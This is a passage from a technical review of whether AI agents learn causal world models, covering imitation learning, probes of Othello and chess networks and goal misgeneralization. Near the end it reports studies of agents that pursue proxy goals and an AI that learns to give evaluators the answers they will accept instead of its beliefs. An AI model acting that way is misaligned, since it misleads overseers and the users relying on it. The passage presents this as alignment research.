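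A planner would do better than either imitator. It would compare what happens after each push, choose the gentle one every time, and keep the cup upright 90 percent of the time. The two parts of the world-action model contain the information for this comparison:

P(y | h, do(a)) = P(y | h) P(a | h, y) / P(a | h)

For a hard push and a fallen cup, this gives 0.26 × 0.77 / 0.4, or 0.5. The formula is valid only if the demonstrator sometimes chose each action and had no hidden reasons for the choice, as in the earlier section on training data. Yu points out that even then, the usual way of running a world-action model doesn't make the comparison.

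Predicting only good futures isn't enough either. A model that always predicted an upright cup would still push hard 27 percent of the time, because the way it infers an action from a future reflects the demonstrator's habits as well as the effects of the pushes. The cup would therefore stay upright only 79 percent of the time.

The part of the model that predicts the future can't replace a planner's model on its own, because it doesn't take the action as an input and so must give the same forecast for both pushes. If a test includes each push equally often, its best forecast is a 30 percent chance of a fall. Yu proves that the resulting error is at least the mutual information between action and outcome, which is about 0.15 bits here.

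### When the recordings can't settle the question

In the cup example, the demonstrator tried both pushes. Yu also constructs a case in which the demonstrator always does the same thing. Suppose every recorded courier takes the old road, which is worth half a point. Nobody has taken the new road. In one possible world it is worth one point, and in another it is worth nothing. The recordings are identical in both worlds, so a learner that has only the recordings must follow the same policy in both. If it takes the new road with probability p, its regret is

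(1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second.

The larger of these is at least 1/4, whatever p is. The learner can limit its regret to 1/4 by tossing a fair coin to choose the road. An imitator of either kind always takes the old road, so its regret is 1/2 in the first world. A single trip on the new road would reveal which world the learner is in and allow zero regret from then on.

Recordings of every action may not be enough either. In another of Yu's examples, the demonstrator's action depends on a coin toss that the recordings leave out. A learner can't tell whether the action or the coin causes the outcome, as with the hidden coin in the first section.

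These proofs are about a learner that sees no results from anyone's experiments and must decide without running its own. Some agents that learn by watching can see the results of others' experiments, and some can run their own before deciding.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether someone could learn to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments. In their simplest task, five variables, A to E, affect one another according to a causal graph that changes in every episode. An expert sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and sees what happens to the others. The expert then uses the results to choose the intervention that will make one particular variable as large as possible.

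Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate recordings of this expert by behavioral cloning. D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly, although a common cause could make them correlate, but in the tests D was the strongest influence on E. The network had to act for itself in the tests, and it achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than did those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or intervening on the variable most strongly correlated with the target.

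The experiments were essential. The reward fell sharply when Lampinen and colleagues replaced them, in both training and testing, with passive observation of the five variables. The network also did worse on new causal structures when its training recordings were less varied. The original recordings covered 1,277 structures. Performance dropped with 428 and was poor with 195.

The network could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to test each of those five once and none of the others, even when it had never seen an expert test that combination.

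A harder task takes place in a simulated room that the agent sees as an image. The objects differ in color, shape and texture, and one of these features determines the reward, but the agent isn't told which. If it is shape, the agent must pick the only object of its shape. The agent first gets several trials with a magic wand that changes an object's features, so it can make an object unique in one feature and see whether picking it earns a reward. In the final trial it has no wand and must use what it learned. The imitator succeeded with new combinations of features, and also when the objects' starting arrangement made all three features harder to test than in any recording.

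This worked much better when the network also learned to predict written explanations of the results, such as a statement that the hidden feature is shape. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture at once, so its appearance didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and networks that had learned to predict explanations about color or texture chose the object that was unique in that feature. The explanations supplied information that the actions lacked, but the network would presumably have followed a wrong explanation just as readily.

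Lampinen and colleagues then described the game in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four example games in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two, then tested it on games where the hidden feature was the third. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither. The examples also had to include failed experiments. When the expert in the examples stopped testing as soon as it found the answer, none of the games included a test of texture, and the model did drastically worse when texture was the hidden feature.

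These tasks are small, with a limited choice of experiments and causal graphs that contain no loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than agents that only watch, and they still regard confounding as a serious problem for passive learners.

### Why the two results are compatible

Lampinen and colleagues' network is a behavioral clone, so Yu's equivalence result applies to it. In the ideal case, it learns exactly how the expert acts given what has happened so far. But that history includes the results of experiments, so a good copy of the expert responds to those results.

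The same would be true of the couriers. Suppose the recordings came from many towns, and each courier tried the new road on the first day, then kept using it if it was worth a point and went back to the old road if the new one was worth nothing. A perfect imitator sent to an unfamiliar town would not know in advance what the new road was worth, but it would know to find out the same way. It would lose at most half a point, on the first day, and have zero regret afterward.

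The expert's knowledge must also come from something the imitator can see. In Ortega and colleagues' paper, the expert already knew which box held the prize, so its choices were evidence about a fact missing from the recordings. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' paper worked out the causal graph from experiments that were in the recordings, so an imitator that repeats those experiments gets the same kind of evidence.

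This imitator learns a strategy from the recordings, not a causal model of the environment it will enter. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't imply that it must have that model beforehand, because the theorem applies only to agents that adapt without trial and error. But the strategy fails where experiments are impossible or too dangerous, or where the agent gets only one attempt.

### Text as a record of experiments

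Language models learn from text, which contains many reports of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues note that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper, and they mention descriptions of debugging as another example. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, point to *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice eats a cake to find out whether it will make her larger or smaller.

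They tested the idea on artificial text from 59,049 known causal models. Each model has four variables, and each variable is a sum of the earlier ones, each multiplied by −1, 0 or 1, plus a constant and some noise. One kind of text gave the results of experiments that fixed the values of at most two variables. The other kind gave answers to counterfactual questions, such as what V4 would have been, given what was observed, if V3 had been 0.9. A network learned to predict the next word, or *token*, in both kinds of text, but for 1,000 of the causal models it saw only the experimental reports.

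The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the other models. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.237. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have learned the structure of each model separately from a general method for answering counterfactual questions, and then combined the two.

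This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the models the network had to distinguish all had the same causal order and no hidden common causes. Even passive observations would have been enough to determine each one. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce causal reasoning, but not that it can overcome confounding.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, made confounding the main difficulty. In 50 test environments that a small language model had not seen in training, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes high values of X occur with low values of Y. Each prompt contained a few records from one environment and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. Xun trained and tested separate models with different kinds of records:

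| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row isn't surprising, since observations alone don't determine the effect. Training on a larger share of questions about interventions made the predicted effects bigger but didn't correct their direction. In the second row, the prompt did contain the evidence the model needed. Doubling the number of intervention records didn't help, but with the observations deleted, the same model got the direction right in 7 of 9 environments. It had learned to use experimental results but often followed the correlation when the prompt also included observations. This makes sense given its training, where most pairs of variables had no hidden common cause and the correlation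 usually matched the direction of the effect.

The four errors in the last row are about as many as chance alone would produce with so few noisy records. This model also predicted the right direction in 12 of 16 environments with larger causal graphs than it had trained on. But every effect of this kind in its training had been positive, and on textbook problems with negative effects, it predicted a positive effect 24 times out of 27. Training on effects of both signs solved this in familiar environments but not on the textbook problems. Xun also trained models with 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times as many. With mixed records, the larger model still gave the wrong direction in 14 of 44 environments. With interventions only, it did so in 3 of 50, although in most of those 50 it predicted almost no effect.

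### Effects that come before their causes

Next-token prediction can also reward a network for using effects as if they were causes. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) trained networks on lists of variables and their values from one causal graph with 64 variables. A variable's causes determine its value, but the value's sign then flips at random a quarter of the time.

Suppose the causes of X imply a value of 1, and X takes that value three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise. The best prediction from the causes alone is the average, 0.5. If the list has also shown an effect that copies X, with a one-in-four chance of a flip, the best prediction rises to 0.8 when the effect is 1 and falls to 0 when it is −1. Using the effect lowers the average squared error in training from 0.75 to 0.6, but it raises the error measured against the value the causes imply from 0.25 to 0.4. It is legitimate to predict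 either X's actual value or the value its causes imply, but only the latter prediction stays correct if someone interferes with the effect.

Arpit proved that the conflict is general, and found that networks trained on lists in mixed order learned to use effects. Putting causes before effects in every training list didn't prevent the problem. Networks trained this way had no chance to use effects, but they didn't learn to ignore them. When Arpit tested them on lists where effects came first, their errors grew with the number of effects.

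The remedy was to show the network each list twice, once in causal order and once with the effects moved forward, and train it to give the same prediction both times. These networks came close to an ideal predictor that uses only causes, even when the inputs had a different average from those in training. But someone has to know which variables are effects to move them, so the method supplies part of the causal knowledge the network is supposed to learn.

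Data in chronological order make the problem easier, because effects can't precede their causes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* proves that under standard conditions, one can recover the causal graph of a time series from how strongly a network's forecasts depend on each past value. *Models with a Cause* proves a similar result for text in which each token depends on earlier ones. Such methods can work less well in practice. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) began with an apparent success at reading causal graphs from a forecasting network's weights, but further tests weakened each initial finding, including an apparent benefit from interventional data. Ordinary text is harder still, because it often mentions the effect before the cause, as in "the ambulance came because someone had fallen".

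### Demonstrators who sometimes act at random

Trainers can also put interventions into the recordings deliberately. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) studies simulated teams whose members have intentions that the recordings don't show. Hidden causes like these can mislead a model. For example, a model trained on recordings of traffic might learn that a car moves because the car beside it does, when both drivers are responding to a green light. Ghosh therefore made each agent replace its expert action with a random one some of the time. A random action can't depend on a hidden intention, so its results show how the environment works.

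The teams had to open two doors in order, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor with one recess. Ghosh trained models to predict what would happen next, then tested them on agents that followed different policies, including adversarial ones. Models trained on more random recorded actions made smaller errors, up to about 100 times smaller in the collision task.

Models with more accurate causal graphs also made better predictions because training with more random actions improved both. Among models trained with equally random actions, graph accuracy was no longer related to prediction accuracy, and a model without a graph predicted just as well from the same data. However, a graph did help in some cases where the agents saw only part of their environment. In one altered version of the two-door task, the model with a graph had about half the error of the model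 without one.

Random actions helped much less when the environment changed. Ghosh tested the models on seven altered environments without retraining them. On the three that rearranged the space, the typical error was 1.9 times the error on the original layout for models trained with almost no random actions, and 5.3 times for those trained almost entirely on random actions. Much of the advantage was therefore specific to places the agents had explored. Randomness didn't necessarily make the predictions worse in absolute terms, because a model with a smaller error on the original layout has a higher ratio for the same error on a new one. When only the rules of movement changed, the error stayed almost the same.

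Too much randomness can also prevent the behavior that the model is supposed to learn about. In the narrow corridor, agents that act at random may never let each other pass. Ghosh suggests choosing the random actions more selectively and advises against using them uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety system.

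## Do trained networks hold the causal models that the theorems describe?

An observer can calculate a causal model of the orchard from the choices of a robust sorting machine. A skeptic might reply that the observer did the calculating, so we learn little about what is inside the machine. Someone with a complete railway timetable, for example, can work out which stations are neighbors, even though the timetable doesn't contain a map.

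Richens and colleagues accept much of this, since they claim only that the policy and the model carry the same information, not that the agent plans with the model or believes it. *Math for AI safety* likewise notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model internally. This equivalence isn't enough for someone who hopes to find and correct an agent's mistaken beliefs.

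*What Capable Agents Must Know* also points out that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If the agent in the dark room heard a fuse blow but never has to use the light, it can forget the noise and perform just as well. The paper also proves that if two agents remember only what their tasks require and have almost no regret on the same set of bets, their memories must sort past experiences into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently.

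### Reading and editing activations

To learn what is inside a network, researchers study its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied the activations of a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

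Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input and predict whether each square is empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much less often than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at best, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes also work if they label discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe's results can therefore depend on which variables the researcher chooses.

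A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different color for one square, then let the network make its prediction. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer because those layers also use unedited information. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In positions that could never occur in a legal game, it averaged 0.06 instead of 2.59. The network's predictions therefore depended on the board it represented, even in positions far from its training data.

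Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning. A network passes if it responds correctly to an edited board, which amounts to choosing well after an intervention. According to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that chooses well after every intervention already has a causal model, so assuming that the network will respond consistently means assuming that it has one. The warning doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' result, because they measured the responses and the network could have failed. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since a network might represent the board accurately and still respond badly to artificial activations.

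### An incoherent map of Manhattan

Accurate predictions of the next move are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence, but a network that is nearly right about next moves can still be far from recovering them.

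They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the network correctly identifies continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each trip gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and one from random walks. On new trips, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

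| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks appear to have learned the map by both older measures, in the second and third columns. Yet when two routes led to the same place, the network trained on shortest routes recognized this only 10 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from routes that the random-walk network generated. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map drawn from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so random errors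 alone do not explain the flaws in the network's map.

The last column gives the results after Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn. Even replacing one turn in a hundred lowered the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent for the network trained on shortest routes.

Training on random behavior also helped in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests and kept playing legally after forced moves. A network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as it had to depart from its chosen moves. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but when two sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it treated them as equivalent only 21 percent of the time.

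### Orbits without Newton's law

Another way to test for a world model is to give a network a little data on a new task and see how it generalizes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is

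F = G m₁m₂ / r²

for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Given the correct force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. In one sample of systems, the predicted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and each of the five samples gave a different formula. The search did recover Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

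The network could learn almost nothing about a planet's mass from the recorded positions, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network the force at two moments in each test orbit, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula they recovered from it, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

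The result also illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from elliptical orbits, without knowing about gravitational force. With Newton's laws, one can also calculate where a planet would go if something pushed it. Nothing pushed a planet in the training data, so the network could predict every position without Newton's laws.

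Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. They gave each board position a random label, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat boards as the same if they had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one network to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

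One would expect this result if networks learn only the distinctions they are tested on in training. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, but a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves at every step, so it can work out the difference when it affects which moves are legal. The result is compatible with Li and colleagues' experiment, because a network can represent the board and use it to choose legal moves without relying on that representation when it learns something new.

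### Results from 2026

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, made the tests harder by adding an adversarial opponent. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, and those with the most data chose legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98 percent of test cases. The opponent played whichever legal move was most likely to draw an illegal reply, and every network made illegal moves against it. The standard network trained on ten million random games did so in 97 percent of its games. The one trained on 16 million human games did so in nearly 40 percent of games with familiar openings and in 86 percent of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

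Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to read the board from each network's last layer. Another opponent tried to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. When networks trained on the human games made illegal moves against it, 81 to 98 percent of those moves were also illegal on the probe's board. The activations evidently contained enough information to reject these moves, but the networks made them anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. However, they read only the last layer and didn't edit the activations, so representations in earlier layers may still have affected the predictions, as they did in Othello.

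The 2026 evidence on large language models is less direct. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) concludes from earlier work that transformers can represent game states and geographic coordinates but are often "reactive rather than truly predictive". *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write world models as programs. Only 28 of 134 valid programs for games had exactly the same structure as the reference. The others usually differed because the language model had added something. Some of these differences may not be errors, since there are several reasonable ways to formalize a game. A program that a language model writes on request may also differ from whatever guides the model's own behavior.

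The newer results confirm the earlier findings for small networks trained on one kind of sequence, but they don't settle whether the most capable current agents have coherent internal models.

### Why the theorems survive these failures

The theorems apply to agents with low regret across many interventions or goals, and most of these networks don't meet that condition. In the taxi experiment, a valid route always remained after a detour, so the best policy would have succeeded every time. With detours at 10 percent of turns, the network trained on shortest routes failed on 92 percent of trips. The theorems imply that an agent whose choices reflect a badly wrong model must do badly under some conditions or goals. The detours and the unfamiliar chess openings were examples of such conditions.

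The random-walk network is harder to explain, because 97 percent of its routes were still valid with random detours at half of all turns, even though its map was incoherent. The results probably differed because the tests examined different outputs. The detour test used only the network's most probable turn at each step. The compression test counted every turn with a probability above 1 percent, and the map came from routes sampled from the network's predictions. The theorems concern only what an agent chooses, so its less likely outputs could be incoherent without contradicting them. An agent can also reach a destination without making the bets that Richens and colleagues use in their proof.

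Current agents may come closer to meeting the theorems' condition. According to *Math for AI safety*, the best AI systems in May 2026 could complete roughly half of software tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours. An agent that often fails can still reveal a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. But this success rate is an average over one kind of task, and the original theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal it covers.

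### Two ways to look for a model

Researchers can look for an agent's world model by querying its behavior or by reading its activations.

| | Querying behavior | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| Access required | The agent's choices | The network's internal activations |
| What the researcher must know | The agent's goal or utility | For a standard probe, which variables to look for |
| What the method recovers | The effects of actions or interventions | Usually the present state |
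| What it can miss | Knowledge the agent doesn't act on | Variables nobody looked for |
| How it can mislead | The agent may not store or use the recovered model | The network may not use the information found |

Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure works unchanged for any agent and environment that meet their assumptions, even if a company keeps the network's weights private. By contrast, researchers may have to retrain a probe whenever the network or its environment changes. It can also be unclear whether the model is in the network or the probe, since a powerful enough probe could compute the board state on its own. Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to look for recurring patterns in activations without specifying which variables matter. *Math for AI safety* raises the question of whether sparse autoencoders find features that the network uses or just a convenient way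 to describe its activations.

Richens and Everitt's querying procedure also has a practical problem, because it assumes unlimited exact answers about the agent's policy. *Math for AI safety* poses a more realistic version as an open problem. Each variable has two values, the observer knows the utility, and the agent's regret is at most δ, but each query returns only one action sampled from the policy. The problem is to determine how many queries the observer needs to recover the causal graph and estimate every probability to within a given error, and how this number depends on δ.

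In the orchard, some kinds of imperfection, such as random errors, are easy to handle. A perfect machine has a single switching point, which an observer can locate to within 0.001 in ten queries by halving the remaining range each time. If the machine answered wrongly at random one time in ten, the observer could ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Fifty queries would then usually be enough.

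Regret causes a harder problem, because an agent with some regret can choose either option when q is near the correct switching point. It could even switch back and forth there, so querying it more often wouldn't reveal the correct point. *Math for AI safety* suggests starting with two-variable diagrams, for which one can calculate exactly which causal models fit the agent's behavior.

Even with unlimited queries, an observer who didn't know the agent's goal couldn't determine its world model. *Math for AI safety* notes that the same behavior fits many combinations of a model and a goal.

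## Why can an agent with a correct causal model pursue the wrong goal?

Even if developers choose a correct reward, an agent can earn it throughout training while pursuing a different goal that happens to call for the same actions. If conditions then change, the agent may competently pursue that goal and fail at the intended one. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, and the unintended goal a proxy goal.

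In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward was right, as in the cases below. This differs from *goal misspecification*, in which a developer or user sets a flawed goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of misspecification in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

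### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels and was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

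The agent's score hides some of this failure, because a player who runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun*, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A program that always moved right and sometimes jumped, regardless of what was on the screen, got it in 55.50 percent. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

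The goals "get to the wall" and "move right" would both explain this behavior. To find out which fit better, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent and its critic had acquired different proxy goals even though the critic guides the agent's learning, and neither goal involved the coin.

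### Shields without monsters

The environment can also change because the agent has succeeded. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed agents on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent gained one point for each apple and lost one for each monster attack. If a monster ran into an agent with a shield, the monster was destroyed and the shield was used up. The best strategy was to focus on shields while there were monsters and on apples afterward.

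Some agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test games, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields that were no longer useful. They collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games did. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

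The short games contained evidence about the intended goal, because the agents earned points for the apples they ate and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in a 25-step game, so training put little pressure on it to change.

### Competent at what?

The competence theorems take the utility as given, and regret is defined relative to that utility. An agent can therefore have zero regret for a proxy goal in every environment but high regret for the intended goal in some of them. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that such an agent has learned the causal network that determines the proxy.

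Suppose the farmer wants the sorting machine to ship ripe fruit. In the training orchard, every ripe fruit is red and every unripe one is green, so a machine that ships red fruit earns the full reward. To ship red fruit reliably after any intervention, it needs a causal model of what makes fruit red, including ripening, the nets that slow ripening, and any dye. If someone dyes an unripe fruit red and tells the machine, it will ship the fruit, even though its causal model correctly implies the fruit is unripe.

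Nothing in the machine's causal model would correct its goal. As Richens and Everitt point out, such a model works for any utility over the same variables. The machine could use it equally well to ship ripe fruit, red fruit or unripe fruit.

Some proxies require much less knowledge. If a machine learned to ship fruit from trees without nets, it would only need to know which trees had nets, and could know nothing about ripeness. Low regret on a proxy guarantees that the agent knows the proxy's causes, but these may not include the causes of what the designer wanted.

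Training data can leave a goal undetermined, just as observations can leave the direction of a causal arrow undetermined. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes stops most of all, and also dislikes night flights and high prices. She twice chose the only non-stop flight on offer. Those choices are equally consistent with disliking stops but liking night flights and high prices, because the non-stop flight ranks first either way. An assistant that learned those preferences could know everything about airlines and still book the worst flight for her from the next list.

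Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, find a similar gap in training for honesty. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers have measurements to check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. The AI might learn to report what it believes or to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true, and either habit can earn full reward in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy that is indifferent between agents with zero regret in every environment may produce the second habit, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

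### A wrong goal distorts the recovered model

An observer who was wrong about the orchard machine's payoffs miscalculated a probability. Mistaking a proxy goal for the intended one can also lead the observer to add a false arrow to the recovered causal model. This is an inference from Richens and Everitt's procedure, and it could happen with the machine that ships red fruit.

The observer believes that the machine is trying to ship ripe fruit, and begins with the first test from the original orchard. The test always removes the net and, with probability 1 − q, also replaces the fruit with an unripe one. Color follows ripeness exactly, so the observer again correctly finds that fruit from a tree without a net has a 0.8 chance of being ripe.

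The observer then repeats the test after someone has covered one fruit in ten, chosen at random, with red dye. Dye doesn't affect ripeness, so the right answer is still 0.8. But the chance that a fruit is red has risen to 0.82 in the first case and from 0 to 0.1 in the second. The machine ships the fruit if

0.82q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.5, or q > 0.556.

The observer still calculates 1/(2q) and gets 0.9. They conclude that dye ripens fruit and add an arrow from color to ripeness that is not in the orchard or the machine's causal model.

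A larger mismatch would be easier to notice. If the dye covered more than one fruit in six, the observer would calculate a probability above 1 and know that one of their assumptions was wrong. They could also test the goal directly by setting both variables and telling the machine that a fruit is unripe and dyed red. If the machine understands the message and still ships the fruit, it is not mistaken about the fruit, so it must not be pursuing ripeness.

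### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

An agent with the right goal can also fail because it has a false belief. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone delivering a pizza is still dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. A better map would fix this, but it would also make a drone delivering a bomb more effective.

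*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans with a transition model and a learned reward model, improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues compare the two kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and it learned to do this by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed this bot skillfully around obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It scored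 far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent could see its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

To separate the two failures in general, Shah and colleagues require that a misgeneralizing agent be *capable* of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training or prompting would be enough to make it perform the task well. They call this definition provisional, and it does not specify what the agent represents internally. The CoinRun agent kept its skill at getting past obstacles, but Langosco and colleagues did not establish that it had a causal model of the game or an explicit goal. Theory shows that an agent with a perfect causal model could fail in this way, while the experiments show only that an agent's skills can carry over to a new setting when its pursuit of the intended goal does not.

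Causal confusion is ambiguous in the same way. A self-driving car that brakes only when its brake light is on might have a wrong model of why drivers brake, or it might be competently pursuing the goal of matching the light. We can't tell which description is better from its behavior on ordinary roads.

### Rare situations and average reward

Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent missed the coin much less often if the coin's position was random in just 2 percent of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why the share of such levels matters, and why it might matter less under a different training objective.

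A *level* is one version of an environment. Given a true goal and a proxy goal, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy has regret greater than C under the true goal. In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the wall is non-distinguishing, while most levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing. In the paper's setting, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

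Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over the training levels. Real training never finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of it. Their Theorem 1 states that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies, once deployed, pursues the proxy perfectly and has regret greater than βC.

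The proof uses a policy that is best for the proxy in every level and, among such policies, worst for the true goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

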